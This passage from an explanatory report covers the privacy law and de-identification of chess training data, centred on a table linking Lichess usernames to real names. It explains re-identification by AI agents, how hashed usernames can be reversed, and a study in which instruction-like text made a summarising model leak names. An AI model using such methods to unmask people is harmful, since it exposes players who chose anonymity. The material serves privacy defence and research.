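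For chess data, the second point means that a file's legal status can depend on who holds it. Ines's games are personal data for the chess site, which has her email address and proof of her title, and for a team that holds an identity table with her name in it. For a team with only the games and her username, copperheron, their status depends on whether anyone could reasonably trace the username to her, and the username searches and AI agents described earlier make that fairly likely. Deloitte was in a different position because the SRB kept the key and Deloitte had no access to it, whereas anyone may be able to find the link between a username and a name on the open web.

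The first point matters for forum posts. Ines's complaints about hospital management are her opinions, so they relate to her. The only thing left to argue is whether she is identifiable.

The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, published in July 2026, take the same relative approach (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). One criterion, according to William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, is that nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record of the same individual in a different dataset. Replacing Lichess usernames with codes would fail this test, because the public archive contains the same moves beside the original usernames. Failing the test isn't decisive, so the organisation must then examine whether the link allows identification in practice. For Ines, that means asking whether copperheron leads to her.

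#### When a trained model is personal data

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the EDPB concluded that regulators should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. To call a model anonymous, a developer must show that there is only an insignificant likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, even by accident. This test also covers all means reasonably likely to be used.

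The tests in the previous section provide evidence about whether a model is anonymous. If a model ranks Ines's name fourth among a million decoys when asked who plays as copperheron, a developer would struggle to call the model anonymous with respect to her. The case for anonymity is stronger for UniMaia, which outputs only chess moves, than for the language model inside it, which can produce text.

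The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, another company that starts using it should make an appropriate check of how the developer trained it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use. A chess project that builds on somebody else's model therefore needs to know about the original corpus as well as its own.

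#### Legitimate interest, step by step

Developers rarely have consent from everyone in a scraped corpus, so they usually rely on the legal ground of legitimate interest. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft open for public comment until the end of October, set out three conditions for relying on it. The developer must be pursuing a legitimate interest, the developer must need the personal data for that purpose, and the interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned must not take precedence.

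Suppose a company wants to train a chess model on prompts filled from an identity table like UniMaia's.

The first condition is easy to meet if the company states its aim clearly. Letting customers ask for an opponent who plays like a particular grandmaster is a lawful and specific aim. In a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, the Court of Justice accepted that a commercial interest could be legitimate. "Player name augmentation", the purpose Siu and Istead list for their table, would not be enough, because it describes what the program does to a prompt but not why.

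Most entries in the table fail the necessity test. In the tennis case, the Court suggested that the association could have asked its members before passing on their details. The chess company could likewise ask players, or use only those who state their names publicly. It would also have to explain why ratings and titles without names would not be enough. UniMaia's developers report no test of what the names added, and naming the player helped CHSM8 only slightly. Imitating a famous player may require that player's name, but few customers would ask for an imitation of a player who isn't famous, such as Ines.

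If some rows remain, the company must weigh its interest against the players', and what the players could reasonably expect counts heavily. A professional with her legal name on a public account might expect a chess model to learn from her games. A player who stayed anonymous under Lichess's rules would expect the opposite, and exposing her name could reveal her opening preparation or connect her to everything else she has posted under the username. The company could reduce the harm by deleting children's rows, removing uncertain matches and letting players object before training.

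Such safeguards mattered in a German case. In May 2025 an appeal court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts. Meta had told users about the plan, let them object, and said that it removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. The ruling supports training on public posts, but a company that uses an identity table adds a direct identifier that the player had left out, so it could not rely on that last safeguard.

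The company can probably make a case for using the link when players publish their own names on the accounts in question, but it likely has a poor case for everyone else.

University researchers have somewhat more freedom. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that the EDPB's adopted guidelines explain when researchers may limit people's rights to object or to have data erased, and describe safeguards such as pseudonymisation and secure processing environments. A university project that publishes names in an open file uses neither safeguard.

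#### Telling the people in the table

An organisation that obtains personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must normally tell that person within a month, or by the time it first passes the data on, if that is sooner. The notice must give the purpose and legal ground for using the data, the person's rights and the data's source. A company using UniMaia's table could describe the source only as a file by an unknown author, once shared on a forum.

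The duty to inform people does not apply if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. At five minutes each, contacting 5,793 people would take about 483 hours, or twelve weeks of full-time work for one person. Whether that is disproportionate depends partly on the risk to the players, which is considerable here. If the company relies on this exception, it must still protect people's interests by other means. It could publish the information, for instance, though Ines is unlikely to find a notice on the website of a company she has never heard of.

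Messaging the account would usually be simpler, and the sender wouldn't need to know the owner's name. But the message wouldn't reach everyone the table affects. If the table wrongly pairs copperheron with Dora, the row is also personal data about Dora. A message to copperheron goes to Ines, who owns the account, so the company has to contact Dora separately, using her real name.

Under the third point of the SRB ruling, if the company collects the names and replaces them with codes before giving the data to a contractor, it still owes the players the information it owed them when it collected the names.

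Following the EDPB's draft advice on scraping would prevent some of this work. The draft recommends using reliable sources, recording when the data was collected and validating it before training. A team that followed it would have rejected UniMaia's table at the start.

#### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. One change would have redefined personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person behind it (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Another would have confirmed that developers can rely on legitimate interest to build and operate AI systems.

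In a joint opinion, the EDPB and the EDPS argued that the revised GDPR definition of personal data "should say what personal data is, instead of what it ...", as quoted in IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also opposed letting the Commission decide later which pseudonymised data would cease to be personal. The head of the EDPS warned that the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

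On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed a position that keeps the existing definition. An earlier Council paper explains a proposed Article 29a, which would move part of the GDPR's introductory text, including the reference to "means reasonably likely to be used", into the binding articles. The article would also require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying people.

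Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council's plan still includes training on personal data under legitimate interest, with a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate a final text only after that. The Council also supports lighter duties to inform people in some "low risk" situations and targeted exemptions for scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

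Until then the current definition applies. The Commission's version would have changed little for anyone holding an identity table, who can identify the people in it by reading it. It could have mattered a lot to a company with only usernames and games, which might have argued that it had no reasonable way to identify the owners and so had no obligations to them.

### The United States

American privacy law gives much more weight to whether information is public. The California Consumer Privacy Act, one of the strongest state laws, excludes "publicly available" information from its definition of personal information. The exclusion covers government records and information that a business reasonably believes was lawfully made available to the general public by the person or by widely distributed media. It also covers information made available by someone the person told, unless she restricted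 it to a specific audience.

If Ines puts her name on her open profile, a company in California can probably treat the link as public. If she tells one friend in confidence and the friend posts it, she has a good argument that she restricted it to a specific audience. The forum table is the hardest case, because a company would have to explain why it reasonably believed that thousands of players, some of whom had chosen to stay anonymous, had made their own names public. The exemption for "publicly available" information therefore protects that company less than its name suggests.

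The Californian law doesn't apply to many dataset builders, because it covers only for-profit businesses above certain sizes and leaves out universities and hobbyists. American universities follow separate federal rules for research on people. These exempt studies that reuse existing identifiable information if it is publicly available, even if someone other than the person concerned made it public. An ethics board could apply the exemption to an identity table because the file is online, and the researchers would not have to ask the players or tell them.

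## Removing or disguising identities before training

Once a team has decided which names it may not use, it can remove them by methods ranging from deleting one file to changing how the model trains. No single method covers all three places where Ines's name can become linked to copperheron: a published dataset, a trained model, and an investigation run with a capable model. The table lists the methods roughly from least to most expensive.

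| Method | Published dataset | Trained model | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the identity table | Removes the easiest look-up | Removes the most direct source of the link | No effect |
| Delete usernames | Stops a text search, but public records can restore the username | Stops learning from the deleted fields | Little effect |
| Use rating bands | Same as deletion, with fewer clues left | Same as deletion | Slightly harder |
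| Use codes | Depends on the key and on how many records share a code | Model learns a code in place of the username | Little effect |
| Scrub free text | Removes most mentions | Removes most mentions | Slightly harder |
| Rewrite free text | Removes most mentions and some of the style | Removes most mentions and some of the style | Harder if the facts change too |
| Train with differential privacy | No effect | Limits learning of links that appear in few places | No effect |

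### Leave out the identity table

Siu and Istead joined UniMaia's identity table to the games only while building prompts, so they could have omitted it without reprocessing 5.2 billion games. The program could have left the real-name slots empty or skipped the templates that contain them.

The results give a rough idea of how much removing names would have hurt UniMaia's performance. On the benchmark of games by very active accounts, UniMaia beat Allie, a chess model that receives the ratings and time limit but no names, by about three percentage points. Without each side's first five moves, the lead was about half a point. Most of UniMaia's lead therefore came from the opening, which its prompts often describe in words. The models differ in many other ways, so the remaining half a point doesn't measure the value of names, but it doesn't suggest that names help much.

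Deleting the table that matches usernames to real names can fail to remove the information because copies survive. Software repositories keep old versions of files, a program may have saved prompts with the names already filled in, and a model trained on those prompts may become the starting point for the next one. Newsletters, biographies and forum posts that link the usernames to real names also remain.

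### Delete the usernames

A program can blank the two username fields in a game record's header, but other fields can still identify the players. The header of the sample record that Lichess publishes with its archive also contains the web addresses of the game and its tournament, the date and time to the second, both ratings, how much each rating changed, and a player's title. UniMaia's processed games include fields for the annotator and for the last comment in the record, where somebody may have typed a name.

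The simplest way to find the players' usernames is to open the game's web address, which shows both. Deleting the address offers limited protection because the moves themselves can serve as a search key. The Lichess archive held 7.95 billion standard rated games in July 2026, so singling out one game takes about 33 bits. During development, UniMaia's average loss was about 1.48, or 2.1 bits of surprisal for each move by one player. At that rate, a game would become unique after about 16 such moves, or eight by each side. Moves in popular openings are much more predictable than average, so some games take longer to separate. By the twentieth move, nearly every game should be unique, and a program can find it in the archive and read the usernames.

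Deleting usernames stops a model from learning which account the material came from, but a person can still look it up. The search reveals only a username, such as copperheron, unless the searcher also has an identity table or some other clue to who owns the account. Forum posts have the same weakness, because a search engine may find the original page from one unusual sentence.

Removing usernames from the training data does not harm most chess models. Developers may still need the usernames to limit the number of games per account and to keep all of an account's games in either the training set or the test set, but a program can delete the field afterwards.

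### Replace usernames with rating bands

A model that imitates players of different strengths needs data on each player's strength. The team can replace the username with a rating range, so that copperheron becomes "1900–1999". Siu and Istead sorted their games into 100-point groups, but they did so to balance the training data and kept the exact ratings.

Players finished 86.5 million standard rated chess games on Lichess in June 2026, or about 33 per second. A record that gives the starting time to the second and both players' exact ratings will therefore usually fit only one game, even without the moves. Replacing the ratings with bands and the time with the year prevents this kind of match, but someone could still look up the game by its moves.

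Each rating band also needs to contain enough people. Ratings above 2500 are rare on Lichess and belong mainly to titled or professional players, so a 100-point band near the top could contain only a handful of accounts. An open-ended band, such as "2500 and above", avoids this. The title also needs to be removed, since "GM, 2500 and above" would shrink the candidate pool.

Training a model on 100-point rating bands should lose little useful detail, though Siu and Istead did not test this directly. When they varied only the rating in UniMaia's prompt, neighbouring ratings produced very similar move predictions.

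Ratings alone are also enough for strong predictions. Allie beat UniMaia by 0.6 to 1 percentage point on three standard tests of human move prediction. *Chessformer* (2026) describes Maia-3, which predicts a move from the position and the two players' ratings. Siu and Istead quote a score of 57.1% for Maia-3 on a set of fast games where UniMaia reached 55.5%, though the comparison is approximate because the figures come from separate evaluations.

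A rating band can't capture one player's habits, so a customer who wants to practise against a particular grandmaster will get an average of strong players instead.

### Replace usernames with codes

Some researchers need to know which records belong to the same person, for example to study how players improve. Replacing each username with its own code preserves that information while hiding the username, as long as nobody can reverse the codes.

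Many programmers first try replacing each username with a hash, a fixed-length string computed from the text. A hash can't be reversed directly, but the same username always gives the same hash, so anyone who collects a site's usernames from the public archive can hash them all and compare the results with the dataset. For a site with 20 million usernames, the hashing takes 0.02 seconds at a billion hashes a second.

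A person without the list could try every possible username. Trying all of the roughly 2.8 trillion eight-character names made of lower-case letters and digits would take 47 minutes at the same speed. A deliberately slow hash only delays the search. At a tenth of a second each, 20 million hashes take 23 days on one processor, or about half an hour on a thousand.

The program mixes a long, secret random number, called a key, into each username before hashing it, so that someone without the key can't reproduce the codes. A 256-bit key has too many possible values for anyone to try them all. But a leak of the key exposes all the usernames at once.

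Destroying the key removes that danger, but a team may not be allowed to do so. *Towards Shared Standards for Pseudonymization of Research Data* (Volodina, Dobnik and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in Sweden, where the ethics authority requires research projects to keep the original data and keys for ten years after release. Destroying the key also would not guarantee anonymity, in law or in practice, if another source could link the pseudonyms to real names.

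#### How one code gives away a thousand games

Chess players whose usernames have been replaced with codes can be re-identified from the public archive of games. Suppose a dataset calls Ines "P-58213" in each of her thousand games. Someone who looks up the moves of any one game in the Lichess archive can find that P-58213 is copperheron, without the key that matches codes to usernames. This also links the other 999 games to her username. An opponent who remembers a single game could do the same from memory.

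Even if the archive disappeared, a thousand games under one code would still reveal a player's recognisable habits. *Mixture of Masters* calls these habits "behavioral fingerprints", and recognition improves steeply as the number of games grows. In forum posts, the facts that copperheron mentioned over five years would make the writer recognisable in the same way.

If the code changes with every game, it no longer links a player's games to each other. The two players could be called "White" and "Black", much as ChessGPT's conversation data calls its speakers "Human 0" and "Human 1". The dataset would then be useless for studying how players improve. As a compromise, the team could give each account a new code after every ten games, which would still show short-term changes but leave much less play by which to recognise someone. Someone could still look up a game by its moves, but each look-up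 would expose one or ten games instead of a thousand.

Volodina and colleagues warn that releasing several differently disguised versions of the same data may let someone merge them and recover the original information. For example, if one release of a set of game records has long-lasting codes for the players and another has exact dates, a program can match the games by their moves and obtain both.

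Codes are most useful inside a team. The people who balance the data and look for duplicates can work with coded accounts, while one program with restricted access holds the key. The team can then delete the codes before training.

### Scrub free text

A scrubbing program can directly delete names and usernames stored in separate fields, but in forum posts, commentary and profile biographies it must first find them in ordinary sentences. For example, it might change "Ines, alias copperheron, won on Tuesday" in a club newsletter to "PERSON, alias USERNAME, won on Tuesday".

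A high detection rate can still leave most people exposed. If a tool catches 95% of mentions and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 50 mentions of one username is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. On average, it misses two or three. It would need to catch 99.9% of mentions to have a 95% chance of catching all 50.

In practice, a detector's misses are not independent across mentions of the same username. A detector that recognises "copperheron" once will probably recognise it again, while a username such as "sunday" may get through every time. Some people are therefore almost fully protected and others hardly at all, and an average detection rate doesn't show who is in which group. When the detector catches only some mentions of a username, a program can search the whole corpus for the same string and remove the mentions that the detector missed. This search will miss shortened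 forms such as "heron", and a person will have to decide what to do when the username is an ordinary word.

If the tool replaces every username it finds with "USERNAME", any it missed are plainly real. Using invented usernames instead makes the missed ones harder to spot, but the team must check that the invented names don't belong to real accounts.

Scrubbing does particular damage to chess writing because many openings and manoeuvres are named after the players who made them famous. A scrubber that removes surnames may turn "the Najdorf" into "the PERSON". A list of protected terms can prevent most of this, and the 3,464-entry opening database that Siu and Istead used would be a good start.

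#### What the tests found

Newer language models find more names than older ones but raise false alarms at about the same rate. Pham and colleagues tested 12 models on more than 12,000 real names that each differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, disease, mineral or bacterium. Even the strongest models missed or misclassified up to 20% of them on average. The researchers built the test to be hard, so the result isn't an error rate for ordinary text, though usernames can be just as ambiguous.

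Finding and removing every name wouldn't be enough to hide people's identities. Lermen and colleagues had a language model remove direct identifiers from summaries of Hacker News accounts. The summaries still included institutions, interests, demographic details and the names of people the user knew, and the researchers' agent identified two thirds of the account owners.

In Wen and Li's interview tests, models also still identified most of the people they had identified before, even when more types of detail were masked. Volodina and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely test whether someone can re-identify people in a disguised text, as well as measure how many names the software found. A team can test for re-identification by repeating its earlier trial with a capable agent on a sample of the scrubbed corpus.

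### Have a language model rewrite the text

A language model can rewrite a post, leaving out identifiers and replacing the writer's style. This removes habits of phrasing that scrubbing leaves behind. It takes more computation than scrubbing because the model has to generate the entire corpus instead of marking a few words.

Rewriting a text gives modest protection when the facts stay the same. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, rewritten texts were harder to attribute, but models still named some of the authors. A model wrote the Hacker News summaries, so they kept little of each user's style, but the agent could still use the facts about users' interests and careers. The summaries were designed to bring out such facts, so ordinary rewriting would probably leave fewer.

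Changing the facts gives more protection, and it more than halved the models' average accuracy in Wen and Li's tests. But a model trained on the untrue text may learn the errors. This conflict is hard to avoid in chess commentary, because changing a move makes the analysis worthless, but a reader can use the original moves to find the game in the archive.

Volodina and colleagues warn that a language model may make a text more fluent but miss some of its meaning. They study the language of people learning Swedish, whose spelling mistakes can be evidence of their first language. Such rewriting would also harm a corpus meant to teach a model how people really write.

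The rewriting model can also let names through. Pham and colleagues tested Clio, a tool that Anthropic uses to summarise conversations with its Claude models without showing anyone the originals. Ambiguous names could become four times as likely to remain when the conversation contained something that looked like an instruction, such as a request to keep a word unchanged. This doesn't require a deliberate attack, so a forum post that says "please spell it copperheron, not copper heron" might have the same effect.

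Large models often run on another company's servers, and a team that uses such a model to disguise identities in private posts discloses the posts to that company. The team should check whether it may share them, or use a smaller model on its own computers and accept weaker results.

### Train with differential privacy

The methods so far all depend on finding something to remove. Differential privacy instead changes the training procedure so that no single piece of the corpus can affect the finished model by more than a set amount, whether or not anyone noticed what that piece contained.

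The guarantee compares two training runs that are identical except that one includes a particular unit of data and the other doesn't. For any outcome, such as a model that answers "Ines" when someone asks who plays as copperheron,

P(outcome with the unit) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the unit) + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy limit, and a smaller limit gives stronger protection. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails.

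To meet the limit, the training program calculates how each unit would change the model's parameters and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then sums the changes from a large batch and adds random noise. The noise hides a detail that appears in only one unit, but the model can still learn patterns that appear in thousands.

#### Why the unit matters

Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model, in this way from start to finish. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a limit of ε = 2, with δ at about one in nine billion, for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (several hundred words). Since e² is about 7.4, any one sequence can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely. If a model that had never seen the club newsletter would name Ines once in a million attempts, a model trained on it would name her at most about seven times in a million.

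Suppose ten different sequences mention the link. The guarantee covers them one at a time, and their limits add up to 10 × 2 = 20. The guarantee would then allow an outcome to become e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely. Multiplying one in a million by that factor gives 485, but no probability can exceed one, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. The allowance δ also grows, to almost 1%.

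Even a single article can be repeated in the training data. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. A newsletter with seven copies would have a combined limit of 14, which allows the probability of an answer to increase by a factor of about 1.2 million, enough to make a one-in-a-million answer certain.

The guarantee describes the worst case, and models may learn much less. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes through the data. Without noise, it learned facts that occurred once per pass. With a limit of 13 or less, it learned none, not even those that occurred 60 times per pass. Adding up the limits for a fact in 60 examples would have given no meaningful guarantee.

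In Google's announcement of VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially can't supply a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues also prompted it with the openings of about a million training passages. They detected no memorised continuations, but found some in every ordinary Gemma model they compared. The test looks for copied text, so it doesn't show whether VaultGemma could link a username to a real name in new wording.

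This kind of training would probably work well for Ines, with her one newsletter, but much less well for a player whose name a program had written into hundreds of prompts, as may have happened with UniMaia's identity table.

Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user would be better than protecting each sequence where the data clearly belongs to users. That can be awkward for a chess corpus, because every game belongs to two players and a newsletter about Ines belongs to a club. The team would also have to keep the usernames until training ended so the program could group each person's data. Adding up the limits for each sequence would not help, since an account with 100 games, each in its own sequence, would reach a limit of 200.

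#### What the model loses

VaultGemma performs much worse than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and about as well as the largest GPT-2 model from 2019. The first two rows below come from Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues. The others come from Ramesh and colleagues, who asked the models to write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims in them.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
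|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Choosing a sensible ending to a passage (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Correct claims in articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Correct claims in articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

On the science topics, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, which was released before the articles existed. Gemma 3 has a newer design and different training data, so not all of the gap between it and VaultGemma comes from privacy. But Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma and is about twice its size, scored 50.3% on the science articles.

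Ramesh and colleagues found that private training led models to state false facts instead of leaving out what they hadn't learned. The noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. Nobody seems to have tested this with usernames, but a model that hasn't learned who copperheron is might name Dora without expressing doubt.

Private training also needs very large batches, so that the noise is small compared with the combined signal. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences. UniMaia used batches of 64 positions, and its whole training set of 67 million positions would fill only 129 batches of VaultGemma's size. A chess project with that much data could use smaller batches, but it would have to accept more noise or a weaker privacy limit.

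Many teams would adapt an existing model and apply differential privacy only during that last stage. This takes less computation but gives weaker protection, because the guarantee doesn't cover what the model learned earlier. Differential privacy can also erase the benefit of the new data. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-J on Wikipedia articles that included new AI topics. Before this training, 32.9% of its claims about those topics were correct. Ordinary training raised the figure to 37.7%. Differentially private training raised it to 33.8% with a privacy-loss limit of 16 and lowered it to 31.6% with a limit of 8.

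### A chess corpus that needs skill level but not identity

Suppose a company wants to build a chess opponent that can play at any strength from beginner to master. It has the Lichess archive, a collection of forum posts and the identity table that Siu and Istead used. Customers will choose a level and won't ask for a named player.

The company doesn't need the identity table or the forum posts, so it leaves both out. That also removes any need for scrubbing or rewriting. It can then decide what to do with each part of a game record:

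| Part of the record | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Usernames | Uses them to keep at most 100 games per account and to separate training accounts from test accounts, then deletes them |
| Titles | Removes games by accounts marked as bots, then deletes the field |
| Ratings | Converts them to 100-point bands, with one band for 2500 and above |
| Rating changes | Deletes them |
| Web address, event, annotator and comments | Deletes them |
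| Date and time | Keeps the year |
| Clock readings | Keeps them only if the model must imitate play under time pressure, and rounds them |
| Time limit, result and moves | Keeps them |
| Complete original record | Deletes it |

After the company applies the limit and makes the split, it no longer needs to know which games belong to the same person, so codes would add nothing.

The company could give the model the rating bands directly, as numbers. Written prompts would again require templates and a language model to read them, and that model's own training corpus would also be a privacy concern. If the company wants prompts, it can start with the UniMaia templates that have no slot for a username, real name or title. If the combinations are evenly spread, 256 of the 2,048 templates should have none of these slots.

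Differential privacy doesn't seem worthwhile for this chess model. It would weaken the model's play to protect a link between usernames and real names that is no longer in the corpus. The training data contains no names and at most 100 games from any account, and the model outputs only chess moves.

Even with rating bands and deleted headers, someone can still match the moves to games in the public archive. The company can avoid creating another copy of the games by publishing only its processing program and the list of archive months it used, so that anyone can rebuild the corpus from Lichess. If it publishes the processed games, someone could trace Ines's games to copperheron, but the archive already shows them under that username, and the corpus adds no real name.

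Before training, a program should search the finished files for every username in the archive. A corpus of moves and numbers should contain none, so a match probably means that someone missed a field. If customers later ask to play against a particular grandmaster, the company can ask that player for permission and add games from the one account she agrees to, without restoring a table of 5,793 people.

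## Recording where the data came from and who agreed

The chess company in the last example needed no names, but other teams have good reasons to keep some, such as those of professionals who show their legal names on their accounts. A team that keeps names needs a provenance record, which UniMaia's identity table lacked. The record documents where the data came from, who made it, on what terms, and what anyone did to it afterwards.

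### What belongs in the record

A record for identity data needs a public part that describes the table as a whole and a private part that holds the evidence for each row. If Ines showed her name on her chess profile, her row in the private part would give the profile's address, the date someone saw her name there, and the account her permission covers. The private part identifies people even more firmly than the table does, so a team that published it to show it had been careful would expose everyone in it.

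The public part should name the original source and the compiler, and explain how the compiler matched usernames to names. A match from the owner's own profile deserves much more trust than one inferred from playing style.

The record should give the error rate along with the check that produced it, because readers can't estimate the number of wrong names from the word "verified" alone. For example, if the compiler compared 300 random rows with the owners' own statements and found two wrong names, the error rate in the sample is 0.7%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be as high as about 2.1%, or some 120 people in a table the size of UniMaia's.

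The record should also state how many players the compiler contacted, how, and how many objected. "We informed the players" could mean thousands of personal messages or one forum post that few players read.

The licence entry should name whoever granted the licence and explain why they had the right to. Each later change needs a date and a hash of the resulting file, so that readers can check whether the record describes their copy. The record also needs a contact for removal requests that will still work after the project ends, since students graduate and forums close.

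### The record for UniMaia's table

Filling in these fields from what Siu and Istead report gives the following result.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| First source | A file that someone shared on a chess forum |
| Compiler | Unknown |
| Date of the matches | Blank (the reference gives 2026, perhaps the year of the re-hosting) |
| Method of matching | Blank |
| Error rate | Blank |
| Notice to the players | Blank |
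| Licence | CC0, from an unknown grantor |
| Later changes | Someone re-hosted the file; the label "anonymized" comes with no account of what anyone removed |
| Contact for removal | Blank (the paper prints only a general address for correspondence) |

The blanks don't come from a general habit of sparse documentation, because Siu and Istead describe in detail how they matched old chess opening names to a current database. They used software to score how similar the names' wording was, then settled the remaining cases by hand, searching the database's edit history and checking the moves on an analysis board. They don't explain how anyone connected a name to a person.

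The paper's summary of extra data sources has columns for purpose, number of entries and licence. Both the opening database and the identity table have every column filled in, so a reviewer who relies on the summary can't tell that the identity table concerns 5,793 people.

When a reviewer finds a blank, the cautious course is to treat every row as a possible guess. The compiler may have written to every player and received their permission, but the reviewer can't assume so.

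Siu and Istead could fill some of the blanks by reporting who re-hosted the file, adding a contact, and estimating the error rate from a sample of rows. They probably can't discover who compiled the file or what the players were told. The licence entry depends on the compiler's identity, so a reviewer should count it as blank too. With that much missing, the realistic choices are to rebuild the table from the owners' own profiles or to do without it.

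### Documentation formats

Several standard formats for documenting datasets include questions about privacy and consent. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, a list of questions and answers modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. One question is whether people can be identified from the dataset, directly or in combination with other data. Others are whether those people knew their data was being collected, whether they consented and whether they could later withdraw consent.

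The question about combining data matters most for pseudonymous accounts, because it applies even to a corpus that contains usernames but no real names. But the answers are free text, and a compiler who thinks usernames are anonymous will answer "no" in good faith.

A dataset card is a shorter description on the dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. The card template's section on personal and sensitive information mentions names and aliases that identify someone, and invites the uploader to describe any anonymisation. Uploaders can leave the section empty or skip the card. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites an analysis of 32,111 documentation pages for models on the same site, which found that only 44.2% of models had a card. The figure may differ for datasets.

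Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. It extends Schema.org, a vocabulary that many websites use to describe their content to search engines (*Croissant*, 2024). Its layers cover general information about a dataset, its files, the structure of its records and the meaning of its fields. A reviewer's program could use it to check the descriptions of thousands of datasets for missing entries.

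Croissant can also describe how to join records in separate files. The paper's example joins images to a table of information about them. A Croissant description of UniMaia's training data could have declared the join between the usernames in the games and those in the identity table, and a program could have flagged that join.

*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) lists among the benefits of Croissant, a metadata format for datasets, that search engines can find a dataset wherever its publisher hosts it and that common machine-learning tools can load it directly. Both features make exposure more likely when the dataset links usernames to real names.

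That paper presents an extension to Croissant for responsible AI, with a text field for personal and sensitive information but none for the risk of re-identification. Of the three formats, only the datasheet has an explicit question about re-identification, and none has a place for a measured rate. A team can still report its results in free text, such as the share of accounts that an agent traced, the share of wrong names, and the model and date of the test. The date matters because a newer model may trace many more accounts.

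Chernov (2026), in *A Policy Profile for Croissant*, proposes making refusal a property of the dataset, with a reference implementation and tests. Rules that software can apply would be more useful than written conditions that often go unread, provided that the software in use checks for those rules.

### What audits have counted

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, has run the largest audits of how datasets record their licence terms. Its first audit, in 2023, covered more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, over 70% of licence entries were missing, and more than half of those present were wrong. Most of those datasets had known authors, so a licence label on a file by an unknown author deserves even less trust.

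The group's *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined 14,000 web domains that feed common training corpora and found that restrictions had spread quickly in a single year. By 2024, site owners had used robots.txt, a file with instructions for crawlers (programs that collect web pages), to close off at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web collection. The share was at least 28% among C4's most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

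The gap between 5% and 45% matters because crawlers can read robots.txt automatically, but terms of service are written for people. A developer whose crawler obeyed every robots.txt file would still have collected a lot of text from sites whose terms restricted crawling.

A follow-up audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, covered nearly 4,000 datasets released between 1990 and 2024. Fewer than a third carried restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets came with a ban on commercial use. The restrictions were lost as people copied and combined the material. If a chess player shares her games on condition that nobody publishes her name, that condition can be lost in the same way when someone copies the games into a new dataset.

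None of these audits counted people who had given consent. "Consent" in the 2024 title refers to permission from website operators. Nobody appears to have measured what share of the people named in a training corpus knew they were in it.

### Why opt-out signals miss people

Site administrators write robots.txt files, and crawlers follow them voluntarily. Suppose the hospital forum where Ines posts blocks AI crawlers and her chess club's site allows them. A crawler that follows both files will skip her complaints about management but collect the club newsletter that gives both her name and her username. Ines can't edit the club's file, and the club secretary who set it up was probably thinking about search results.

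*Consent in Crisis* describes robots.txt and terms of service as the status quo "out of practicality", though poor at conveying people's intentions. Really Simple Licensing, a standard that publishers launched in 2025, lets a site add licence and payment terms to its robots.txt file. This gives publishers more options but does nothing for people described on someone else's page. The EDPB's draft advice to avoid sites that block scraping has the same limit, since it protects Ines only if a site's administrator shares her wishes.

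Opt-outs for individuals usually cover only what a person gives to the company. According to OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, users can opt out of having their content used for training. Ines could keep her own chats out of a corpus this way, but not the club's newsletter.

None of these signals would have covered UniMaia's data. Lichess offers its game archive as a download, and someone shared the identity table as a file, so no crawler visited a page with instructions on it.

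### Disclosure laws

Laws in the EU and California now require some developers to publish summaries of their training data. A person might hope to learn from these summaries whether a corpus contains her username and real name.

#### The EU's template

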